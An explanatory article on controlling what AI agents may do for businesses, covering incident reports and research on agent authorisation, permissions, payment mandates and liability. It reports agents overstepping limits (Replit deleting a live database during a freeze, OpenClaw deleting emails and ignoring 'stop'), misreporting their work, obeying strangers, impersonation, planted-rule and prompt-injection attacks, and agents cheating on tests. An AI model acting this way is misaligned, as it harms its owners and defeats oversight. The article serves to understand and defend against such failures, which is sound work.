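*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises the full test, which used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. Without the written limit, the agent sometimes failed to infer it from the task, and people giving instructions at work rarely spell out everything an assistant should leave alone.

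The software around the model also affected how often agents took unrequested actions. The rate was substantially lower in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than in more permissive products.

A second test, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks, across 20 combinations of agent software and model. Its scenarios were built to provoke the behaviour, so an ordinary user should not expect one task in five to go wrong. But the failures occurred in more than one product. In the paper's example of a routine data-transfer task, all four combinations leaked the passwords or keys of a live system.

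### A mistake about what the action will affect

An agent can also be wrong about the facts while staying within the task as it understands it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that thinks something exists only for testing when other people are using it.

A mistake of this kind may have contributed to an incident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit that builds software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

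When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorised commands and ignoring instructions to wait for human approval, and said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent rated the damage at 95 out of 100. These answers are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a convincing confession even if it has no record of why it went wrong.

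Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development, where programmers build and test, had deleted data from production, the live system. The agent may have misjudged which data its command would affect, but that can't be the whole explanation if it had also been told to change nothing without approval.

The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state. He recovered the data himself. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the claim. An owner who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding records that still existed.

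Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. NDTV adds that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause. The separation and the planning mode don't depend on the agent heeding a freeze. A development agent with no access to the live database can't delete it by mistake.

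### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent she had told to wait. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a language model to a person's files, messages and accounts. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had managed a test inbox successfully for weeks.

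According to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she then pointed the agent at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. One of its commands, labelled the "nuclear option" in an accompanying note, was to throw away everything older than 15 February that was not already on a list of emails to keep.

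Yue was away from the computer, so she used her phone to try to stop the agent. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, and in another of its notes it described looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to her Mac mini to stop it. By The Daily Star's account, it had binned or archived hundreds of emails.

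She did not explain in her posts why the messages failed. A message can stop an agent only if the software passes it to the model between steps and the model then follows it. Even that may be too late for a command already running, such as a loop that deletes old mail. A business that plans to supervise an agent by chat should therefore test whether "stop" works while the agent is busy.

Yue attributed the deletions to compaction. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and she said her original instruction was lost in the process. Someone on X suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one. Her explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the compaction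 summary that would confirm it.

### How compaction loses a restriction

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This text, called the context, includes the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and everything its tools have returned. When a long job approaches the limit, the software usually asks a model to summarise the conversation, then discards the original and lets the agent continue from the summary, a process called compaction.

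A summary written so that an agent can continue a job tends to keep the goal and the progress so far. The next step depends on "review the inbox and find emails to delete" but not on "wait for my approval", so the summary may omit the second instruction. If it does, the agent has a list of unwanted emails and a delete tool, but no instruction to wait before using it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment modelled on Yue's case. The researchers told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent could list, read and delete emails. After about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the software compacted the conversation, and the researchers then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion.

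In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the restriction. The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five ways of saying "continue", so they were not fully separate trials, but the difference between 0 and 30 is still large.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Keeping an instruction in the context makes an agent more likely to follow it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

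Across a wider set of tests, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tried kept only 17 per cent of such restrictions on average. The methods kept more of them in shorter conversations. Labelling a restriction as important sometimes helped too, but the largest gain in one set of tests was only from 24 to 38 per cent. A separate small model preserved over 90 per cent of restrictions by reading each user message, keeping a list of restrictions and attaching the list to every summary.

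Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that models also differ widely in how many rules they lose. They gave programming agents a long task with three rules against cheating and checked which rules were missing from each summary. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51, even though the software's instructions explicitly said to keep constraints. Losses built up over a run because each summary drew on the previous one and nothing restored a missing rule.

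The same team examined 44 real sessions between people and programming agents. The summaries kept 81 per cent of the users' instructions. This was far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests, which mostly used smaller models and inserted restrictions into long, often unrelated conversations. But the summaries dropped 37 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6 per cent of those about what to build. An owner could therefore see the agent making good progress on the right task and have no sign that the summary had dropped a prohibition.

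A dropped rule does not explain every violation. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, agents that cheated had begun doing so before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the context.

### A vague request read as consent

Sometimes the agent has the full instruction and reads too much into it. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

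The furniture maker could easily give an equally vague instruction. "Sort out the late hinges" might mean finding out what happened, writing to the supplier or cancelling the order. A new employee would probably ask before cancelling, partly because they would have to face the supplier and the workshop if they were wrong. An agent that picks the most thorough interpretation can cancel the order in seconds.

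Vague requests can also lack an end point. Researchers in the *Agents of Chaos* study told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They first asked it to devise its own way of keeping track of which messages it had answered, then restricted it to unread emails. If a supplier had sent one of those messages, it would have received the same reply several times.

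### Taking orders from strangers

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty AI researchers spend two weeks using six OpenClaw agents and trying to break them. Their paper, *Agents of Chaos*, looks mainly at what agents do when people other than their owners give them instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two, Doug and Mira, on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and accounts for email and Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions.

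The set-up was deliberately permissive. OpenClaw's security advice says its agents are not meant to serve several users, and the researchers gave them more access than the default. They wanted to show that certain failures could happen, so their cases don't measure how often an ordinary firm would see them. The report describes eleven main cases, including one success.

| Case | What people did | What followed |
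|---|---|---|
| 1. A secret | A non-owner pressed an agent to delete an email | The agent wiped its own email set-up, but the email stayed on the provider's server |
| 2. Other people's mail | A non-owner claimed to need records urgently | The agent handed over details of 124 emails and the text of nine |
| 3. Personal data | A non-owner asked for whole emails after the agent refused to give a Social Security number | The agent sent the emails with the number, bank details and medical details in them |
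| 4. Loops | A non-owner told two agents to keep answering each other | They exchanged messages for about an hour |
| 5. Storage | A non-owner sent a series of emails with large attachments | The email server stopped working, and the agent had not warned its owner |
| 6. The model's provider | A researcher asked about politically sensitive subjects | Kimi's provider repeatedly cut the answers off with an "unknown error" |
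| 7. Guilt | A researcher complained that an agent had named them in public | The agent deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server |
| 8. A false owner | A researcher copied the owner's display name in a new private chat | The agent deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access |
| 9. Cooperation | A researcher asked one agent to teach another to download papers | The agents solved the problem together |
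| 10. Planted rules | A non-owner edited a rulebook that the agent had agreed to follow | The agent removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down |
| 11. Defamation | A researcher posing as the owner invented an emergency | The agent emailed a false accusation to its whole contact list |

The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful, even when the requests did nothing for the owner. They often judged a request by its wording. In the third case, the agent recognised that a Social Security number was private, then sent the same number when it was part of a longer email.

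Shapira and colleagues trace much of this to how language models work. A model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's message and the contents of a web page as text in the same context. The operating instructions can name the owner, but the model has no reliable way to check who wrote a message. This is also why a model may follow commands that an attacker has planted in a document, which is called prompt injection. For example, a purchasing agent might receive a supplier's invoice containing an instruction to update the supplier's bank details.

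The agents did resist some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, and another rejected more than 14 versions of a request that used fake system commands and similar tricks. An agent also noticed the different permanent ID when a researcher copied its owner's display name in a channel it already knew. The impersonation worked only in a new private chat, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt.

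The agents resisted inconsistently, however. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model. In the rulebook case, the agent refused about half the time at first. The researcher then reworded the planted rules, sometimes using the agent's stated reasons for refusing, and eventually got it to comply every time. If a firm's agent answers public email, strangers can make repeated attempts in the same way.

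In several cases, an agent's account of its work did not match what had happened. In the first case, Ash, one of the Kimi agents, said it had deleted the secret, but its owner could still see the email in the provider's mailbox. In the seventh, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then answered the next person who wrote. When a non-owner asked it to keep checking a file, it started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the set-up was complete. An owner relying on reports like these would not know there was anything to undo.

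### Which causes need a limit outside the model

Better models should reduce some of these failures. The gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 may mean that newer models write better summaries, although Salle and colleagues can't separate this from the effects of training on longer contexts. A better model could also ask which branches the user meant, or check whether a database is live before changing it, and developers can train models to do all of these things.

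Improvement is less certain when the model lacks the facts it needs. If a test database and a live one look identical to the agent, better judgement may not help it tell them apart. The same is true of a message from a stranger using the owner's name. The software around the agent can check an account's permanent ID or require a login, but the model can't verify the sender by reading the message more carefully. Shapira and colleagues warn that giving agents more abilities without solving such problems may make them less safe.

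Even an improved model may lose, misread or disregard a prohibition in its prompt. If the agent lacks permission for an action, the software blocks it whatever the model writes. Had Yue's agent been able only to read her mail, compaction could still have erased her instruction, but the agent could not have deleted anything. She would have had to delete the emails herself or grant further access after reading the agent's suggestions. That is little extra work for a one-off clear-out, but more for a firm that wants hundreds of routine orders placed each day.

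The limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could edit the files that held their rules, so anyone who persuaded an agent to edit those files could permanently remove a restriction.

Removing one tool may not be enough either. The agent in the first case had no tool for deleting an email, but it could run any command on its machine, so it wiped the whole email set-up instead. Its owner had to reinstall it by hand. Similarly, removing the furniture maker's "cancel order" button would not prevent a cancellation if the agent could still email the supplier.

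## Who may authorise an action outside the company?

An agent's authority to pay a supplier or cancel an order comes from the company, usually through an employee. At the furniture maker, the directors might let the purchasing manager commit up to $10,000 per order. The manager might let a buyer commit up to $6,000, and the buyer might let the agent spend up to $1,000 a month on screws and fittings. If the agent directs a second agent that places orders, it can let that agent spend some or all of the $1,000.

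Nobody in this chain can pass on more authority than they hold. The buyer can't authorise the agent to sign a $9,000 contract, because the buyer can't sign one either. The agent can't get around its own limit by asking a second agent to place a larger order.

An agent's tools may let it do far more than it is authorised to do. If it has the company card number, it can spend up to the card's limit, regardless of the buyer's instructions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do. It uses *grant* for the part of a user's authority that an agent receives under stated conditions, and *approval* for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step or of a wider grant.

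Permission for one step doesn't extend to the next. In Zhou and Zhang's main example, an assistant writes a report from company records, asks another agent to review it and sends it to an outside recipient. Permission to read the records doesn't allow the assistant to upload them to an online analysis service, share them with the reviewing agent or email them to anyone.

The authority a task needs also depends on how the agent does it. Suppose the buyer asks which hinge supplier has been cheapest. The agent could compare old invoices on the firm's own computer, or it could upload them to an outside service, which would disclose what every supplier charges. Zhou and Zhang write the condition for an acceptable plan as A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions plan π needs and G is the set the agent currently has. If no adequate plan meets this condition, the agent can ask for more permissions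 or offer a more modest result. A buyer who sees only the upload plan may approve it without learning that the agent could have compared the invoices on the firm's computer.

### Why a supplier's email is not permission

The supplier is not part of this chain. The agent needs information from the supplier's emails, such as whether the hinges have shipped or the price has gone up, but the supplier can't authorise the agent to pay a higher price. Some agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study wrongly carried out requests from people who were not their owners.

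Zhou and Zhang distinguish between evidence for a choice the agent may already make and a request for more authority. In their example, a company lets an agent send a summary to its contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, so the agent can use it to find the right address. Another document contains a request to copy in Bob. That would add a recipient, which only someone with authority over the summary can approve.

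A company can decide in advance that some documents carry instructions, so an agent can't tell from a document's type alone whether it authorises an action. A manager's task list, for example, might authorise a fixed set of actions. Limiting the form of an answer doesn't ensure that the person answering has authority. If the agent asks "Is this draft approved for release?" and accepts only yes or no, it can still send confidential data out of the company after a "yes" from the wrong person.

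Colleagues can also supply facts that an agent treats as permission. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an article by a practitioner, describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its powers for the wrong party.

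### Rules that firms already have for employees

Firms limited employees' authority long before they had AI agents. Common methods are spending limits, a second signature on large payments, and a rule that whoever requests a payment can't also make it. All of these can apply to agents with some changes to each.

A spending limit can fail when an agent divides its work among several others, because no single spender keeps track of the total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the company ends up with two items. To prevent this, the company needs a shared record of the allowance outside the agents. Before an agent buys, the software checks the remaining allowance and reserves the amount in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last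 $200.

Retries can break the limit in the same way. If the supplier's website stops responding during a purchase, the order may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software handles this by attaching the same identifier to each attempt so the supplier can recognise a duplicate. But an agent may react to the delay by splitting the order or trying a different tool, so the identifiers no longer match. Until the supplier confirms what happened, the firm should treat the money as possibly spent.

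With a second signature, a bad payment goes out only if two people are both careless or dishonest. Two agents built on the same model may misread an invoice in the same way, so a second agent's signature could add little. A human's signature still helps, provided the agent can't produce it itself. According to Biometric Update, an approval record means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button, and riskier requests should require something the agent can't supply, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

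Separating requests from payments probably carries over best, because software can enforce it by keeping the card number from the agent that requests the payment. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which a custodian program keeps the credentials, checks that the user approved the specific operation, and then carries it out. The paying side still has to compare the request with records the agent didn't write, such as the original order and the delivery record. If it takes both the amount and the bank account from the agent's request, it will pay a fraudulent invoice just as the agent would.

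A firm can rely on written policy for many limits that no software enforces, because a buyer who exceeds a limit may lose their job. The threat of dismissal has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent.

### Putting limits into credentials

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit in its instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that books a holiday. The user could give it a card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but then the budget holds only if the model behaves reliably and nobody manipulates it. South and colleagues prefer to authorise the agent on specific booking services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit.

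Their design builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one online service use another on a person's behalf. For example, a calendar app can use it to read someone's flight times from an airline. South and colleagues add signed digital records, called tokens, that link the agent to its principal:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include its known limitations.
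- The delegation token carries the person's signature, refers to the other two tokens, and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

Before accepting an order, a supplier could check these tokens to see which buyer the agent represents and whether the order is within the agent's limits. Without them, the supplier has to judge the agent's authority by appearances, which can have legal consequences for the firm that owns the agent.

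South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("chase late orders") from limits on resources ("read this supplier's orders, change nothing"). Ordinary software can enforce resource limits exactly, because files, accounts and web addresses can be listed. Task limits are harder to define, so the paper treats them as guidance on top of the resource limits. A user could describe the limits in plain language, have a language model translate them into formal rules, and correct and approve the result. People may miss subtle errors in the translation, especially in a long set of rules. South and colleagues leave measuring the translation's reliability to future work.

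The same method can carry limits from one agent to another. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on the user's restrictions. The accounting agent replies with its formal interpretation of them, such as read-only access to the vendor names and totals of 2025 transactions. The user or the project-management agent approves this version, and the system logs it.

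A valid credential can still allow too much. Zhou and Zhang return to the summary for Alice, where the user's rule correctly names the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that lets the agent send email without restricting the content or recipient. The mail service would accept this credential as genuine even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. They write the missing requirement, that the controls allow only what the policy permits, as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, E is everything those controls allow to happen, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms.

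A list of permitted recipients fixes part of the email problem. The furniture maker's mail system could reject any message to an address outside its supplier list, and its bank could refuse payments to unlisted accounts. The agent must not be able to edit either list. Even then, the agent could send the firm's cost calculations to a supplier on the list, so the firm also needs to limit what the agent can send.

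Credentials also determine what the firm can find out afterwards. If an agent uses a shared administrator account, the log records that account but not who asked for the change. Biometric Update names two existing OAuth extensions that help. Token Exchange records both the person and the agent acting for them, and Rich Authorization Requests can restrict a permission to one action on one resource.

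These controls work best inside one company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A firm that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. In a marketplace with shared rules, it depends on other firms to follow them, and on the open internet it may deal with unknown agents under no common authority. The furniture maker can revoke its own agent's credential, but it can't do that to an agent that a supplier runs.

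### A purchase under a signed mandate

Payment is one area where companies are trying to agree on shared rules. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to AP2's documentation, existing payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a trusted website, so they can't show whether someone authorised an agent to make a particular purchase. AP2 addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay.

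AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases with and without a person present. Suppose the furniture maker's buyer wants 2,000 replacement hinges for no more than $6,000 and doesn't want to wait at a screen while the agent looks for them. The purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate limits what it may buy, and the payment mandate limits how much it may pay.
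2. A trusted screen shows these limits to the buyer, who signs them. Conventional code must run this screen, with no language model involved. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds the hinges for $5,800. The merchant sends it a signed checkout with the goods and the price.
4. The agent completes two "closed" mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a cryptographic hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
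5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. The provider checks the purchase against the buyer's limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The merchant checks the fingerprint and the buyer's limits on the goods. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor issue receipts, which both sides can use as evidence in a dispute.

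If the buyer is present, the process is shorter. The buyer sees the finished checkout and signs the closed mandates directly.

The mandates are good evidence that the buyer accepted certain limits and that this agent approved a purchase within them. AP2 also accepts signatures from agent providers on an agreed list, but this evidence is less direct because the merchant has to trust the provider's claim that the user consented.

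The agent writes the mandates, and AP2 doesn't cover how it works out what the user wants. If the buyer needed brass hinges but signed a mandate for "hinges", steel ones would pass every check. The signature also doesn't show that the furniture maker allows this buyer to spend $6,000. Unless the firm connects the signing screen to its own spending rules, a junior employee could sign a valid mandate for an amount they have no authority to spend.

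AP2 treats an agent as a potential attacker but still relies on it to follow one important rule. An agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, because it might otherwise use one permission for several purchases. A faulty agent could break this rule. The credential provider is probably best placed to notice because it sees the payment requests, but a firm would want to confirm that its provider checks for reuse.

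Version 0.2 leaves others to define how shopping agents delegate to one another and how disputes are resolved. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping, mandates apply only when both the business and the shopping platform support them, according to the protocol's *AP2 Mandates*.

### What one approval covers

A useful approval specifies the recipient, the amount, the exact content and the period. Each prevents a different mistake in the hinge example.

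| Part of the approval | Example | Possible result if the approval omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The supplier's sales manager | The agent copies the complaint to the supplier's other customers |
| Amount | $5,800, including delivery | The agent accepts a $400 charge for express delivery |
| Exact content | The text and attachments the buyer read | The agent adds a sentence the buyer never saw |
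| Period | Until 5 pm today | The complaint goes out next week, after the hinges have arrived |

Suppose the buyer approves an email complaining to a supplier. Before sending it, the agent reads a new message from the supplier and adds that delivery on Friday would be fine. If the approval gate records only that the buyer approved an email to this supplier, it lets the new version through. The supplier then has a later deadline in writing, and the firm's log shows the buyer's approval next to text the buyer never read.

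The firm can prevent this by storing the approved text and sending that copy. Or it can compare fingerprints of the approved and outgoing versions, as AP2 does with checkouts, and ask for a new approval if anything has changed. The comparison should include attachments and hidden recipients, since a different spreadsheet can do more damage than a changed sentence.

Biometric Update applies the same idea to an employee named Emily, who needs to view a dashboard. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the identical request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Emily must confirm again for a different dashboard or a higher level of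 access.

An approved message can become wrong even if its text doesn't change, as when a complaint about undelivered hinges is approved at ten and the hinges arrive at eleven. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking again whether an approval still applies when the action takes effect, because someone may have withdrawn it or the recipient may have changed jobs. Withdrawing permission by cancelling an agent's credential stops future requests but doesn't cancel an order that the supplier has already received.

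Exact approvals lead to more requests. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing one approval for all the steps that carry out a single decision. Uploading a photo of the damaged packaging, attaching it and sending the email are three tool calls that carry out one decision by the buyer. For routine work, a firm may want to approve a whole class of actions in advance.

### 186 deals without asking

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a very broad standing authorisation that Anthropic tried in December 2025. The company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco who wanted to buy and sell personal belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted and how their agent should negotiate. Each person then received an agent with $100 to spend.

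The agents posted offers and bargained on Slack for a week without returning to their owners for consent, and the owners couldn't intervene. In the market whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

Most participants were satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the agent had the money and had correctly worked out what he liked. If the agent had needed his approval for the deal, he would probably have said that he already had that snowboard.

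Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging any goods. Two of the four versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. When Anthropic compared the same items across all four versions, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large for goods with a median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

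The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher initial asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction.

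A spending limit caps the loss on a purchase but doesn't show whether the price was good. An owner who looks only for purchases over budget would miss a weak agent that regularly overpays by $2. Comparing some of the agent's purchases with other quotes would be more informative.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a business could safely give its agents this much freedom. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, the goods were cheap, and nobody had much reason to cheat. Anthropic also says the set-up doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

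### When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should ask

Model developers also publish rules about when a model should stop and ask. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

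ChatGPT's manual of ethics and values ranks who can instruct the model. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The ranking does not include a supplier whose email the agent reads.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the new examples:

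- Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits, such as $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the job. It must then stay within them, even if going beyond them would benefit the user.
- A model with permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 should still stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. Fraudsters who pose as suppliers often begin with such a change.
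- If a company's internal wiki tells the model to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights, the model should ask for confirmation, because someone may have tampered with the page.

In the invoice example, the model should ask the user before paying, even though the payment is within the limit, because the facts no longer match what the user had in mind when giving permission. A spending cap in the payment system would let the invoice through, but a list of approved bank accounts would catch it, so a firm doesn't have to depend on the model to notice.

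In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi points to a new rule that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. The guidance on controlling side effects has also moved from the "root" level, which only OpenAI controls, to a level that users can override with explicit instructions. He regrets this, though he reports an assessment by the AI model Opus that the move changes nothing functionally, given what users could already do. Either way, a business that tells its agent never to ask questions may switch off some of the caution that the examples describe.

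According to thezvi, OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution, which sets out its expectations for Claude, emphasises character and virtue, and the latest revision has if anything widened the gap. OpenAI's approach makes it easier for a customer to test a model. The furniture maker could send its agent a routine invoice with a new bank account and see whether it stops. A model with good general judgement might cope better with a case that nobody wrote down, but that is harder to check in advance. thezvi also says many of OpenAI's new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases.

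Anthropic's practice varies between experiments. In the later Project Vend shops, a person had to authorise every purchase from a supplier, while the agents in Project Deal could act without anyone's approval.

Published rules describe how a developer wants its model to behave, but the model may not follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. A firm that gives an agent access to its bank account should therefore test the particular model it uses and repeat the test when the developer updates it.

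## Who answers for the action, and who bears its cost?

When an agent does something it shouldn't have, someone else has to bear any loss, because an AI model is not a legal person and owns nothing. That may be the firm that used the agent, the company that built it, a supplier it dealt with, or someone who had no part in the deal. Contract law covers cases where the agent made or changed a deal, and negligence and product liability law cover injury and damage. Some losses are too small for anyone to sue over, such as the hour a supplier's clerk spends sorting out confused emails.

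### A deal that nobody read

The main US law on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record without review by a person. The drafters' examples included a car maker and a supplier whose computers order parts from each other. Proskauer thinks that today's AI agents arguably fit the definition too.

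Section 14 of the Act covers contracts that such programs make. Under Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they know, or have reason to know, will make the agent complete the deal.

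Suppose the furniture maker's agent agrees with a supplier's sales agent to buy 2,000 hinges for $5,800, and nobody at either firm reads the exchange. The furniture maker can't refuse to pay merely because no employee saw the price, but it may have other grounds, since section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law. UETA applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of legal slides, raises the question of whether a merchant who agreed to sell online also consented to deal with AI agents.

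A federal law, E-SIGN, also requires the agent's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. Under UETA's official commentary, the program is a tool, and the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". The same firm often controlled both the programming and the use of an old ordering system. With an AI agent, one company trains the model, another may build the product, and the furniture maker writes a two-line instruction. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that builds an agent to favour certain shops, even when they are poor value for the user. The user would probably still have to pay the shop, because the user set the agent to work, but might have a claim against the developer.

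### Authority and mistake

The furniture maker's buyer allowed the agent to spend $1,000 a month. If the agent orders $5,800 of hinges, the firm may want to argue that it never gave the agent that authority. But a court would also look at apparent authority, which depends on what the firm led the supplier to believe. If the agent writes from the purchasing department's address and the firm has paid for its earlier orders, it appears entitled to order hinges. The supplier couldn't have known about a limit in the agent's instructions. The firm has a much better argument if the supplier can see the limit, for example in a signed mandate.

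Apparent authority applies only if the other side reasonably believed that the agent was authorised to act. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British shop whose owner described a dispute with a customer on Reddit in February 2026. The customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80 per cent, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The customer would have struggled to argue that this looked like a normal discount, especially after the checkout had rejected the code. But the account comes from an anonymous post, and no court considered the dispute.

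Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally have to keep their chatbots' promises, because they choose the software and can test it, while a customer can't tell which promises the business authorised. She would not let a standard disclaimer change this. The objection is that firms would then adopt such software more slowly. That seems acceptable if customers would otherwise have to pay for the errors, although a small shop may find it harder to test a chatbot than she assumes.

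A firm can also claim that the contract rests on a mistake. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that under English law, a contract usually still binds a party that made a mistake unless the other side knew of it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when he meant per piece, and the court found that the buyer must have realised. If the furniture maker's agent ordered 2,000 boxes of hinges instead of 2,000 hinges, an experienced sales manager at the supplier might also realise the mistake. If the supplier's own agent accepted the order within seconds, a court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts as the supplier's.

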